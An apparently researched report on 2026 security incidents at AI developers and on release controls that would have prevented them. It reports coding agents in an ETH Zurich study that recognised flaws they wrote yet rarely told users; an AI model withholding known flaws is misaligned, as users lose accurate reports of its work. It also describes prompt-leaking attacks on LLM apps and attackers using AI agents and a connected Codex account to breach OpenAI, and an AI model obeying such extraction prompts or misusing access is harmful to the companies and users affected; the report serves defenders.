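Sigrid Jin, a developer in Korea, expected Anthropic to take action against the copies, and overnight used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in Python and published it as Claw-Code. The project received about 100,000 bookmarks and became the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history, according to Jenkins, who writes for the intellectual property blog IPKat. A version in the programming language Rust followed. Jeff Brown, an adviser at the security research firm IANS, said of the takedowns that "they just changed its file extension" (IANS, *Anthropic’s Claude Code Leak Exposes Safety Gaps, Offers a Playbook for Rivals*, 2026).

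Before coding agents, translating a program of this size would have taken a team far longer than a night. Anthropic's takedown request covered only direct copies, not the rewrites. To have the rewrites removed, the company would have to show that it owns the copyright in the original and that the rewrites infringe it, and both points are uncertain.

Ownership is doubtful because Claude wrote most of the program (about 90%, by the estimate Jenkins cites), and US copyright requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court refused protection for a picture that its owner said a machine had made on its own, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The US Copyright Office says it will refuse protection where the AI system, not its user, determined the traditional elements of authorship. Copyright in Claude Code therefore depends on how much the engineers controlled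 what Claude wrote. A person who describes a feature and accepts whatever comes back has a weaker claim than one who reworks the result line by line.

wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* argues that Anthropic may be left with nothing. Its engineers contributed the design, which copyright does not cover. Copyright does cover the specific code, but a model wrote that.

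This argument goes too far, because people can hold copyright in their part of a work that AI helped make. In 2023 the Copyright Office protected the text and arrangement of a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not the individual pictures, which an AI model had generated. Anthropic could similarly claim copyright in the code that its engineers wrote or substantially changed, and perhaps in the way they selected and arranged the rest. An outsider can't tell how many of the 512,000 lines that would cover.

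Cherny's remark that Claude wrote all of Claude Code promotes the product but weakens Anthropic's legal position, because a defendant in a copyright case could quote it to argue that no human wrote the code.

If Anthropic does own the code, it would still have to show that Claw-Code infringes its copyright. Changing the programming language does not by itself avoid infringement, because a translation can count as a derivative work, which needs the owner's permission. Companies that want to imitate a program without infringing often use a "clean room", in which one group studies the original and describes what it does, and a second group, which has never seen the code, writes the new version from that description.

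NodeSource called Claw-Code a clean-room project, but Jenkins thought it probably lacked originality and was therefore a derivative work. If the same person or model read the leaked code and then wrote the replacement, the project lacked the separation between reader and writer that clean-room work requires.

Jin might also rely on fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court allowed Google to copy part of a programming interface so that programmers could apply their existing skills on a new platform. That ruling is of limited help to Jin because Claw-Code does much the same job as Claude Code and could take paying customers from it. According to the project, independent audits found none of Anthropic's proprietary code in Claw-Code. When Jenkins wrote on April 30, nobody had tested that claim in court and Claw-Code was still online.

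### Whether it was a security breach

Anthropic's claim that the source code leak was "not a security breach" is true if a breach means getting past a security measure. Shou did not need a stolen password or a flaw in Anthropic's systems to get the map, because the company had put it in a public registry. The claim is also true if a breach must involve personal data, provided that Anthropic is right about what the package contained. Many people searched the code for secrets, and by April 5 hari7261 had found no public proof that the leak exposed credentials.

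The claim is false if a breach means any loss of confidentiality. This is a common way to think about security, and it makes every leak a breach, even an accidental one. Anthropic clearly considered the code confidential, since it kept the source closed and had lawyers try to get copies removed. The exposure of the website files was also a breach by this definition.

The company also presents "packaging issue" and "breach" as alternatives, when both can be true. The code got out through a packaging issue, and the resulting loss of secrecy may still be a breach. AkitaOnRails similarly objected that the statement was technically true but ignored the result, which was the same either way.

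An intruder with access to Anthropic's systems might have gone on to copy customer records or alter the next release before it reached users, but downloading the package gave nobody that kind of access. The accident was worse than a typical theft in one respect, because a thief may keep stolen code private or sell it to a few buyers, whereas Anthropic made its code available to every competitor and attacker at once. IANS recommended that companies add accidental code leaks to their incident plans and rehearse a rapid takedown.

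## Intrusions and thefts at OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic

In at least five publicly known cases between early 2023 and October 2026, outsiders got into systems belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, the French AI developer Mistral or their suppliers. In the worst one, the intruders could have read the source code for OpenAI's products. The evidence is uneven because the only detailed account of most cases comes from the intruder or the company.

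### OpenAI's internal forum, 2023

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's newest technologies. The public found out in July 2024 from Cade Metz's New York Times article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets*. According to Metz's sources, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Metz did not report how the hacker got in or how long the access lasted.

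OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the intrusion in April 2023. They decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI. Nobody outside the company could question either judgement for more than a year.

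A theft can matter even if no customer data is taken. Engineers on a forum explain what they tried and why it worked, and a competitor might learn more from that than from the same amount of code. After the intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him, for reasons the two sides dispute. The company told the Times that it disagreed with his description of its security, including this incident.

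### Mythos Preview through a vendor

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that only selected organisations would have access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model described in the draft it had exposed in March. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online group had been using the model since the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access through that job. The group guessed the model's online location from how Anthropic had named earlier models.

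Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Bloomberg's source said the group was curious about new models and was not using this one for hacking.

The group could send requests to Mythos but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could stop the group by cutting off its access. The incident is still awkward for Anthropic, which had limited the release because it thought the model could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Enforcing that limit depended on its contractors' staff and systems as well as its own.

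### The TanStack worm

TanStack is a collection of free software for building user interfaces, with more than 177 million downloads a week. In May 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP used it for a supply-chain attack known as Mini Shai-Hulud. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* explains that the attackers exploited a badly configured step in TanStack's release pipeline. This let them release malicious versions under TanStack's name, with valid signatures and provenance, without needing a maintainer's password.

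The malware collected credentials from the machines of developers who installed it. If it found an npm publishing token, it used the token to release infected versions of that developer's packages. Software that spreads by itself this way is called a worm.

The worm reached Mistral through one developer's device. Mistral publishes software development kits (SDKs), packages that customers build into their own programs to call its models. According to Mistral's advisory (2026), the worm uploaded infected SDK versions to npm late on May 11 (UTC) and to PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python, about two hours later. Each set stayed up for roughly three hours.

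The nine infected npm versions did no harm because they tried to run a file that did not exist. When a program on a Linux machine loaded the single infected PyPI version, it started a hidden process that searched for credentials. Mistral told affected customers to replace every secret the machine could reach and to check their own caches and mirrors for copies of the package. It did not say how many customers had installed it.

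The same attack infected two employees' devices at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published on May 13, the malware got into some of the internal source code repositories that those two employees could open. OpenAI said that the attackers took "only limited credential material" and no code, and that it had found no sign that anyone had used the stolen credentials. It hired an outside forensics firm, replaced all the credentials in those repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. It did not say when the infection happened or how long the malware was active.

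The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. A signing certificate lets a computer confirm that a program comes from the company named on it, so a thief who has the certificate and its secret key can pass off malware as an OpenAI app. OpenAI said it was replacing its certificates as a precaution, but it also described the keys as "impacted" and did not say outright whether the attackers had copied them. It checked its published software and found no unauthorised changes.

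Mac users had to update their OpenAI apps by June 12, when OpenAI planned to cancel the old certificate. It waited a month because cancelling the certificate would make macOS block new downloads and first launches of apps signed with it. In the meantime OpenAI relied on notarisation, a separate check in which Apple scans an app so that macOS will open it without a warning. OpenAI had blocked new notarisations under the old certificate, so a fake app could run only if the user overrode the warning.

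OpenAI was unusually open about why its defences had failed. After the attack on axios in March, it had begun introducing protective settings on staff devices, including one that blocks package versions published too recently. When the worm arrived about six weeks later, the two devices did not yet have these settings, which OpenAI said would have prevented the download. It did not explain why two ordinary staff devices could reach the signing certificates for all its apps, which is arguably the more serious weakness. With tighter access, the company might have lost a few passwords but no certificates.

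### What the attackers took from Mistral

TeamPCP soon advertised about 450 of Mistral's repositories for sale, totaling 5 GB. It described them as internal code for training, fine-tuning, testing and running models, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The group asked for $25,000, said the price was negotiable and invited Mistral to bid. It said it would release everything for free if no buyer came forward within a week.

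Mistral confirmed to the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers had compromised a "codebase management system", a tool for storing and managing code. It said the affected data was not part of its core code repositories, and the attackers had not reached its hosted services, the user data it manages or its research and testing environments.

The advisory is harder to reconcile with this. In it, Mistral mentioned an affected developer device and "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure", but did not discuss stolen repositories. The two accounts are compatible if the worm took a credential from the device and the attackers used that credential to open a code store that Mistral does not count as infrastructure. But a customer who relied on the advisory, which Mistral marked as closed on May 14, would not have learned that anyone had accessed the company's code.

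On September 17, someone again offered Mistral's source code for sale on a criminal forum. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* that Mistral denied the next day that anyone had broken into its systems. The code looked much like the material from May, according to *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026). If it was the same material, Mistral's denial was accurate, but the stolen code was still on sale four months later.

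Mistral has therefore confirmed that the attackers published infected packages under its name, got into a system that held code and affected some data there. The claims about the number of repositories and their contents come only from the people trying to sell them. The total size is plausible for source code, at about 11 MB per repository, but too small for the weights of a large model, since even a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 GB in the usual format. The low price also suggests that the sellers did not think they had Mistral's most valuable secrets, although they may simply have wanted a quick sale.

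### Hacktron and OpenAI's source code

In July 2026 three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, got much further into OpenAI's systems than the worm had, and then told OpenAI. They described the work in *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026).

The researchers began with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on a program called Discourse. Discourse passed certain uploaded images to a widely used image library that had a security flaw. The library's developers had changed the faulty code a year earlier, but the change had not reached the version that Discourse installed. The researchers took control of the forum with an image crafted to exploit the flaw.

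Staff and customers sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. A misconfiguration in that login system let the researchers get from the forum into several employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts. At least one employee had connected Codex to GitHub so that the agent could work on the company's code, and the researchers could use that connection too.

They had Codex open a harmless pull request in OpenAI's main internal repository, which proved they had access without reading anything sensitive. An attacker could have read the code, but altering OpenAI's products would have been harder because someone would still have had to approve the change. The pull request was number 1,186,742. GitHub numbers pull requests and bug reports in a single sequence, so the repository had already received more than a million of them combined.

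*Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that sources told the Wall Street Journal the repository contains OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". If so, the researchers got closer to the company's most valuable knowledge than the 2023 forum hacker did. They also thought they could have reached employees' Slack messages and emails through other connected services.

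Both stages of the break-in depended on AI. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to find the flaw in the image library and write a first version of the attack. That version worked on their own copy of the forum but not on OpenAI's. Claude Opus 5 came out the next day and quickly got past the protection that had stopped the attack. The effort took less than 72 hours, from the first look at the forum's image uploads to the pull request.

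Hacktron reported the break-in to OpenAI within about five hours of taking over the forum. It then entered the employees' accounts to demonstrate the consequences, added this to its report and stopped. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report. The quick fix does not show how long the login system had been open to the same attack, or whether anyone else had exploited the flaw.

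Hacktron dates both the break-in and the report to July 25, while Deutscher dates the report to June 24. Hacktron's date is almost certainly right, because Hacktron says in its timeline that Discourse replied the next day, a Sunday, and July 26 was a Sunday.

Hacktron's post is dated September 13, seven weeks after the fix, and the wider press covered the story on September 18. As of September 19, OpenAI had not publicly described the login flaw, according to The Hacker News. The detailed account therefore comes from Hacktron, which sells security testing and benefits from the publicity, but OpenAI has confirmed the core of it by fixing the flaw and paying for the report.

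OpenAI paid $6,500 through its bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws in systems that the company allows them to test. It added that its rules explicitly excluded the forum, and that the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". Such exclusions make sense because Discourse hosts the forum, and OpenAI can't freely give strangers permission to attack another company's servers. But criminals don't follow these rules, and in this case the forum was the way into OpenAI's systems.

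The reward was also small for access to a company's main repository. TeamPCP wanted almost four times as much for files that Mistral considered outside its core code. In November OpenAI raised its top payment for exceptional critical findings to $172,000, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

### Cathedral and Anthropic's business systems

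Anthropic had a similar dispute with Cathedral, a security start-up, in October 2026. Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said Cathedral had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

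Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk. Anthropic has a good case if the danger is that someone steals a model or alters the product, because Cathedral reached neither the weights nor the code. But that is little comfort to employees whose salaries were visible to strangers, or to customers whose details were exposed. Criminals can also use contact details and internal messages to write convincing fraudulent emails, which could help them gain further access.

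Anthropic also said that Cathedral had broken the rules of its bug bounty, while Cathedral said that it had followed the standards of security research. Researchers generally consider it responsible to take no more data than they need, report privately and give the owner time to fix the flaw. Both companies could be right, because a bounty programme can set narrower limits than these, for instance by excluding some systems altogether.

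Each side had a commercial interest in its version of events. Cathedral was promoting a business that finds such weaknesses, and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public that same month. The dispute evidently did not deter OpenAI, which announced on November 2 that Cathedral's researchers would help test its defences, using OpenAI's models and working with its staff. Testing by invitation avoids the argument over permission, because the company agrees in advance to what the researchers may attack.

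### The cases compared

| Case | Way in | What the outsiders reached | How long it stayed open | Who made it public | What the company said |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Not public | Staff discussions of new technology | Not public | The press, over a year later | No customer or partner data taken |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A contractor's access and a guessed location | Use of a restricted model, without its weights | About two weeks before the press report | The press | No evidence of any effect on its own systems |
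| TanStack at Mistral, May 2026 | Infected package on a developer's device | SDK releases and a code management system; the attackers claim 450 repositories | About three hours for each set of packages; unknown for the code | Mistral (packages) and the attackers (repositories) | Core code and user data unaffected |
| TanStack at OpenAI, May 2026 | Infected package on two staff devices | Credentials in some internal repositories, which also held signing certificates | Not public | OpenAI | No evidence of harm to user data, products or intellectual property |
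| Hacktron at OpenAI, July 2026 | Flaws in the public forum and the login system | Employees' accounts and the main code repository | Fixed about 14 hours after the report; unknown before it | The researchers | Fixed; the forum was outside the bounty rules |
| Cathedral at Anthropic, October 2026 | Third-party software | Business systems, including salaries, messages and some customer details | Entry took under 12 hours; total time unclear | The researchers | Limited intrusion; risk overstated and bounty rules broken |

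Suppliers or outside software were involved in every case where it is known how the intruders got in. But six entries are too few to support a general rule, and they are not a representative sample of incidents at AI developers.

The public knows about these cases because someone chose to publish them, usually for a practical reason. Hacktron and Cathedral gained publicity, and TeamPCP needed a buyer. In May 2026 Mistral and OpenAI had to ask customers to remove or update software, so they could hardly keep the incidents secret. OpenAI did not announce the 2023 incident, which required no action from customers. These reasons do not settle whether the law required any of the companies to report.

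If a spy copies source code and tells nobody, the theft becomes public only if the victim or the authorities notice and disclose it. In October 2026, for example, police arrested a former OpenAI employee accused of hiding a recording device in the company's offices, and much of what is known about the case comes from court filings. OpenAI appears three times in the table and Google not at all. Google may have better security, or it may have attracted less attention from researchers or disclosed less.

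A company's statement that it found "no evidence" of theft is reassuring only if the company kept detailed logs and searched them thoroughly. Of the companies in these cases, OpenAI described its search in the most detail. Its report on TanStack mentions an outside forensics firm and a review of past notarisations, but OpenAI did not publish the firm's findings.

Incident databases can make weak claims look firmer. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an entry in a public AI incident monitor, states as fact that the hackers stole 450 repositories of source code and training data. The hackers had advertised code used for training, not training data, and Mistral had not confirmed the number. The summary is labelled as AI-written, but a researcher who counts entries in the database may never read the label.

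## Which release controls stop which failures

According to InfoQ, any one of three easy precautions would have kept the source map out of Claude Code's package: adding a line to npm's settings to exclude map files, listing the only files to include, or checking the package's contents before uploading it. None of them would have helped against the worm that reached OpenAI and Mistral six weeks later. Each release control addresses a fairly narrow kind of failure, so a developer needs several.

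### What goes into the package

Developers can limit which files npm publishes by listing the files to exclude in ".npmignore" or the files to include in the "files" setting. npm's *Developer guide* notes that listing the files to include is sometimes easier to manage.

The allow-list is also safer when an engineer forgets to add a new file to the list. The omission may break the program, and somebody will notice. With a block list, the same omission makes the file public, and the program works as before.

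But an allow-list can be too broad. In an example from Flavio Copes' *Package foundations*, the list allows the whole "dist" folder, which holds the built program, so the package includes two source maps that the build tool had put there. A list like this could also have let Claude Code's map through. To keep maps out, the developer has to list individual files or add a rule that excludes maps.

The next control is to inspect the finished package. The command "npm pack" creates the archive without uploading it, so an engineer or a script can list the files inside. A script can also compare that list with the previous release's and stop the release if there is a new file, which catches mistakes that nobody thought to write a rule for. The developer should then upload that same archive, which npm allows, because a second build might produce different contents. Comparing file names won't reveal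 a password added to an existing file.

npm also suggests publishing from a fresh copy of the repository. This keeps out stray files from an engineer's machine, but not a map that the build itself creates.

Limits on size and file type are cruder but very easy to automate. Claude Code's source map was several times the size of the program, so a rule that stopped any release much larger than the last would have caught it. The malware in the TanStack packages included a file of about 2.3 MB, which a tight limit might also have caught. Size limits don't catch small files, though, such as one containing a stolen password or a complete system prompt.

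Secret scanners search for text that looks like a password, token or key, and some then test whether the credential still works. They miss secrets with no recognisable format, and they do not flag ordinary source code. If Anthropic was right that the Claude Code package contained no credentials, a secret scan would have passed it.

None of these checks stops users from extracting a system prompt by talking to the product. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 apps on six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store. They sent each app questions designed to make it reveal its prompt, and repeated every question ten times. The apps' developers or two independent reviewers confirmed the results. About 89% of the apps (1,064) revealed their prompts, and about half of these had explicit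 instructions not to.

Of the leaked prompts, 1.6% contained access secrets such as keys to other companies' services. Nobody needs to put a key in a prompt, and developers can scan prompts for secrets just as they scan code. They should probably assume that the public will read everything else in them.

### Storage and access

If Anthropic's content management system had kept uploads private by default, forgetting to change the setting would have left a file missing from a web page instead of exposing a draft. The *Secure Software Development Framework* (2022), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that software makers ship products with secure default settings. A company that buys such a system can also test it by regularly trying to open its own unpublished files without logging in.

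Private storage does not stop an intruder who has a valid login. NIST therefore also recommends "least privilege", which means giving people and tools access only to the code they need. Restricting tools has become more important with coding agents. The Hacktron researchers reached OpenAI's main repository through an agent that an employee had connected to it, and narrower permissions for that agent would have limited what they could do.

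### Second approvals and short-lived credentials

Two-person release requires at least one person other than the author to approve a change. This is how SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a public standard for protecting software while developers build and distribute it, addresses the threat of someone adding malicious code without review. A second approval makes it harder for one dishonest engineer, or an attacker with one engineer's password, to alter the product. But reviewers normally read changes to the source code, so they would not normally see a source map, which appears only after the build.

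It is less clear what counts as a second party when AI does the reviewing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a change to Claude Code that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. That many rounds may catch a lot of bugs, but if the same model writes and reviews the code, it may miss the same problems both times.

Staged publishing, npm's queue for releases awaiting approval, moves the decision to release to the end of the pipeline. A maintainer can download and inspect the waiting archive before approving it. GitHub recommends restricting the build service to staging, so that npm rejects any attempt by that workflow to publish directly. The approver can be the engineer who wrote the change, so a team that wants a second person to approve releases has to arrange that itself.

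Which failures the approval stops also depends on how carefully the maintainer inspects the release. A maintainer who reads only the package's name and version can spot an unplanned release, but not an extra file in a planned one. npm's *Staged publishing* describes a feature that lets maintainers approve up to 100 packages with one confirmation, which is convenient for large projects but makes it tempting to skip the inspection.

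Short-lived publishing credentials protect against theft because they expire within minutes, whereas a thief who finds a long-lived token on a laptop can use it months later. Until September 2026, some maintainers still had to keep a long-lived token because npm let only one automated workflow per package publish with short-lived credentials. GitHub now allows several, for example one for finished versions and another for test versions. An attacker already inside the build machine can still use a short-lived credential before it expires, as happened in the attack on TanStack.

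### Why malware can carry a valid attestation

SLSA grades how far users can rely on a provenance attestation's record of where a package came from. SLSA's *Build* sets out three levels above zero:

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | A record of how the developer built the package, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the code |
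| Build L2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | A service that also prevents builds from influencing one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

An L1 record is trivial to forge. At L2, forgery takes a deliberate attack, though SLSA concedes that it may be an easy one.

The TanStack attack shows the difference between L2 and L3. According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code from a separate copy of the repository on the morning of May 11, 2026 (UTC). TanStack automatically measured how each proposed change would affect the size of its packages, and this check ran the attacker's code without anyone's approval.

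That code put malicious files into a cache, a store of downloaded packages that later builds reuse to save time. It saved them under the name the release workflow would look up. The attacker then emptied the proposal and closed it, so it looked harmless.

Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix. The release workflow started, loaded the poisoned cache and ran the malware, which took the short-lived publishing credential from the build machine's memory. Through this run and a second one, the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within about six minutes. The workflow's own publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed.

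The attestations on these packages accurately named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, because the malware had published the packages from there. They could not show that the malware was running inside the workflow at the time.

*Malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance* described an attack as the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid L3 attestations. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) disputes that the attestations were L3. The signatures were valid, but the build service did not meet the L3 requirements, and npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2. An L3 service would have blocked the poisoned cache and kept the malware from accessing the signing identity. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but its published requirements support its position. Users who checked only for a valid attestation had no warning, and the packages would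 also have passed a stricter check that they came from the expected workflow.

L3 guarantees that the service faithfully turned the source into a package, but not that the source is harmless or the settings are sensible. Even a perfectly isolated build of Claude Code would have included the source map. On GitHub, developers reach L3 by using a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so they have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

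Alerts on unusual releases could also have limited the damage. Both of the runs that published malware failed, and failed runs don't usually publish new versions. SLSA says an alert for this would have detected the attack within minutes. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and heard about the malware from an outside researcher roughly 20 minutes after the last upload. Its maintainers thought they had been lucky, because the malware might have gone unnoticed for hours longer if it had not broken the tests.

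Staged publishing would probably have stopped the attack if TanStack had allowed its workflow only to submit versions to the queue, since 84 unplanned versions would have been hard to miss. GitHub made the feature generally available 11 days after the attack. On June 26 it also closed the route the attacker had used to write to the cache, according to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*, though companies that run GitHub on their own servers may not have the same protection.

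An independent party can also build the same source on separate machines and compare the results. A poisoned package would differ from the clean one if the build normally gives identical output. Outsiders can try this with OpenAI's Codex tool because its source is open. For Claude Code, Anthropic would have to do it internally or give someone access to the code.

### Other people's software

Developers also have to keep up with flaws in the software they use. NIST's guide to patching describes it as routine preventive maintenance, but installing updates promptly may not be enough. In the Hacktron case, the fix for the image library had not reached Discourse, so OpenAI could have had the latest Discourse release and still been vulnerable. To find such a problem, a company or its supplier needs an inventory of each product's components, and someone has to check it against published flaws.

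Waiting to install new package releases often protects against malicious ones. Researchers spotted the TanStack malware in under an hour, and npm and PyPI each offered Mistral's infected packages for about three hours. A company that installs no release less than a day old would have avoided both. OpenAI was still rolling out this kind of setting when the worm arrived. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so engineers need a way to make exceptions.

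Since July 2026, npm has scanned each new package for malware before anyone can install it, which usually takes about five minutes, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). npm may then release the package, block it or hold it for a person to examine. A source map is not malware, so this scan probably would not stop another leak like Claude Code's.

### The controls matched to the cases

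Except for OpenAI's statement that its new settings would have prevented the infected download, the matches below are inferences from the public accounts.

| Case | Controls most likely to have stopped or limited it | Controls that would have done little |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's website files | Private-by-default storage; regular tests from outside | Package checks, signing, provenance |
| Claude Code's source map | A narrow allow-list; inspection of the archive; a size or file-type limit | Secret scanning, signing, provenance at any level |
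| TanStack's malicious releases | Isolated builds (L3); staged publishing; alerts on failed runs | Signing, L2 provenance, short-lived credentials |
| TanStack worm at OpenAI | A delay on new package versions; tighter access to signing certificates | Checks on OpenAI's own packages |
| TanStack worm at Mistral | A delay on new package versions; staged publishing for its SDKs | Checking that TanStack's attestation was valid |
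| Hacktron at OpenAI | Patching of components inside Discourse; a correctly configured login system; narrower permissions for agents | Package checks, signing, provenance |
| Mythos Preview | Tighter control of contractors' access | All the release controls |
| Cathedral at Anthropic | Probably patching or narrower access for third-party software; the details are not public | Package checks, provenance |
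| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | Unknown, because the way in is not public | Package checks, provenance |

Signing and provenance get the most technical attention, but at the level npm provides, they would not by themselves have prevented any of these cases. They are still useful because L2 provenance stops an attacker from passing off an impostor package as one built from the real source, and it helps investigators work out which build produced a bad release. The two accidents at Anthropic, however, called for much simpler controls.

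### More automation or slower releases

Anthropic's Boris Cherny concluded from the source code leak that a manual step "should have been better automated", ITPro reported. He takes the same view of engineering in general, and in June 2026 he advised companies to build a reusable skill for an AI agent whenever someone has to do a task, so that the agent can handle similar tasks in future, according to Lichtenberg. The obvious alternative is to release less often and have people check each release more carefully.

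An illustrative calculation helps to compare the two. Suppose that each release has a 1-in-2,000 chance of a packaging error that exposes internal files, and that a developer makes 400 releases a year. These numbers are invented. The chance of at least one exposure in a year is then:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^400 ≈ 18%

If an automated check catches 95% of the errors, the chance for each release falls to 1 in 40,000, and the yearly figure becomes:

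1 − (1 − 0.000025)^400 ≈ 1%

Over five years the chance of an exposure would be about 63% without the check and 5% with it.

To reduce the risk to 1% a year by slowing down alone, the developer would have to cut its releases from 400 to about 20. Halving the number of releases would still leave a risk of nearly 10%. If the extra care also halved the chance of an error in each release, the risk would fall to about 5%, still higher than with the check and all 400 releases. Cherny therefore has the better argument for packaging errors. A script can compare two lists of files in seconds, and it is as reliable on the 300th release as on the first.

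The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real ones often aren't. A wrong build setting can put a source map into every release until someone corrects it. A check that catches 95% of errors on average may miss one particular type every time, and someone may also switch the check off. Anthropic removed an exposed source map in 2025, and the same fault came back a year later. Developers can guard against such failures by occasionally putting a decoy file in a test release and confirming that the pipeline blocks it.

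Slower release makes more sense for problems that nobody has written a check for. A gradual rollout limits how many customers suffer from a bug like the ones that made Claude Code worse in March and April. It does not help with leaks, because one download of a public package is enough to expose everything in it.

Developers can also combine the two approaches. A script checks every archive, and a person reviews the differences it reports before approving the release from the queue. At five minutes each, 400 approvals would take about 33 hours a year. That is little staff time for a large company, but urgent fixes would be briefly delayed if nobody was available to approve them.

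### How often controls are missing

Large scans suggest that many companies lack even basic checks for secrets. In November 2025 the security company Wiz reported that it had searched GitHub for secrets belonging to 50 leading private AI companies from a Forbes list and had verified leaks from 65% of them. Some of the secrets were in places that ordinary scans often skip, such as deleted forks and employees' personal repositories. Nearly half of Wiz's attempts to warn the companies failed to reach anyone or got no reply.

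GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, covers far more code but says less about AI developers. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, it counted about 29 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Secrets appeared in 3.2% of commits that Claude Code helped write, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. Claude Code may not have caused the difference, since it also attracts beginners and people working in a hurry.

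Wiz sells security products too, so both companies benefit from alarming results. Wiz's main finding is hard to dismiss, because it counted only secrets it had verified. But one forgotten key is enough to put a company in the 65%, and the figure does not measure how much damage the keys could have done. Neither scan covered private code, where most of these companies keep their products.

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, ETH Zurich academics Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) studied whether coding agents copy security flaws from the code around them.

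In their first experiment, agents had to write a web application in a folder that already held unrelated applications. The 96 tasks consisted of 24 applications in each of four programming frameworks. The researchers prepared secure and insecure versions of the neighbouring applications, then measured how often the agents' code both worked and withstood a set of attacks. This success rate was on average 3.4 percentage points lower with insecure neighbours than with none, and 4.4 points higher with secure ones.

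The second experiment used five real open-source projects in C and C++, languages in which a small mistake can let an attacker corrupt a program's memory. The researchers removed a piece of code that had once contained a known flaw and asked an agent to write it again. Each task had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check and one in which it did not. The researchers then ran an input known to trigger the flaw.

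The difference here was much larger. Across 20 pairs of tasks and five models, the share of secure results averaged 35.4 percentage points lower when the surrounding code was insecure. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also copied flaws.

Instructions helped only partly. Without instructions, the gap between secure and insecure surroundings ranged from 25 to 49 points, depending on the model. Telling agents to follow the project's existing style widened it to between 39 and 55. Warning them not to copy bugs, or reminding them about security in general, narrowed it to between 11 and 32.

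Sun and colleagues took flawed code from three of the models and asked each model whether the code it had just written contained any bugs. On average, the models identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. But they rarely mentioned it unprompted; in their final messages to the user, Claude Opus 5.5 warned of the flaw in 11.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

Because the task was the same in both versions, the experiment gives good evidence that the surrounding code caused the difference. Its figures don't measure how often agents introduce flaws in everyday work, because the researchers deliberately chose places where a flaw was possible and similar code existed nearby, and they edited some of that nearby code to make it less secure. Twenty pairs is also a small sample.

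The results support a separate review step after an agent finishes writing, even if the same model does the review. They also suggest that reviewers should look beyond the new code. Anthropic's automated reviewer apparently does this already, since InfoQ reports that it spent most of its effort on existing code. Sun and colleagues did not test build settings, but if a neighbouring project's configuration lacks a file rule, an agent that copies it could plausibly leave out the rule too.

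### Why developers guard weights more strictly than code

The best-known scale for protecting AI models applies to their weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND defined five security levels by the type of attacker a developer could probably stop. A developer at SL1 can stop amateurs, and at SL2, professionals looking for easy targets. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 covers routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and SL5 covers their top-priority operations. RAND thought developers would need help from national security agencies to reach SL5.

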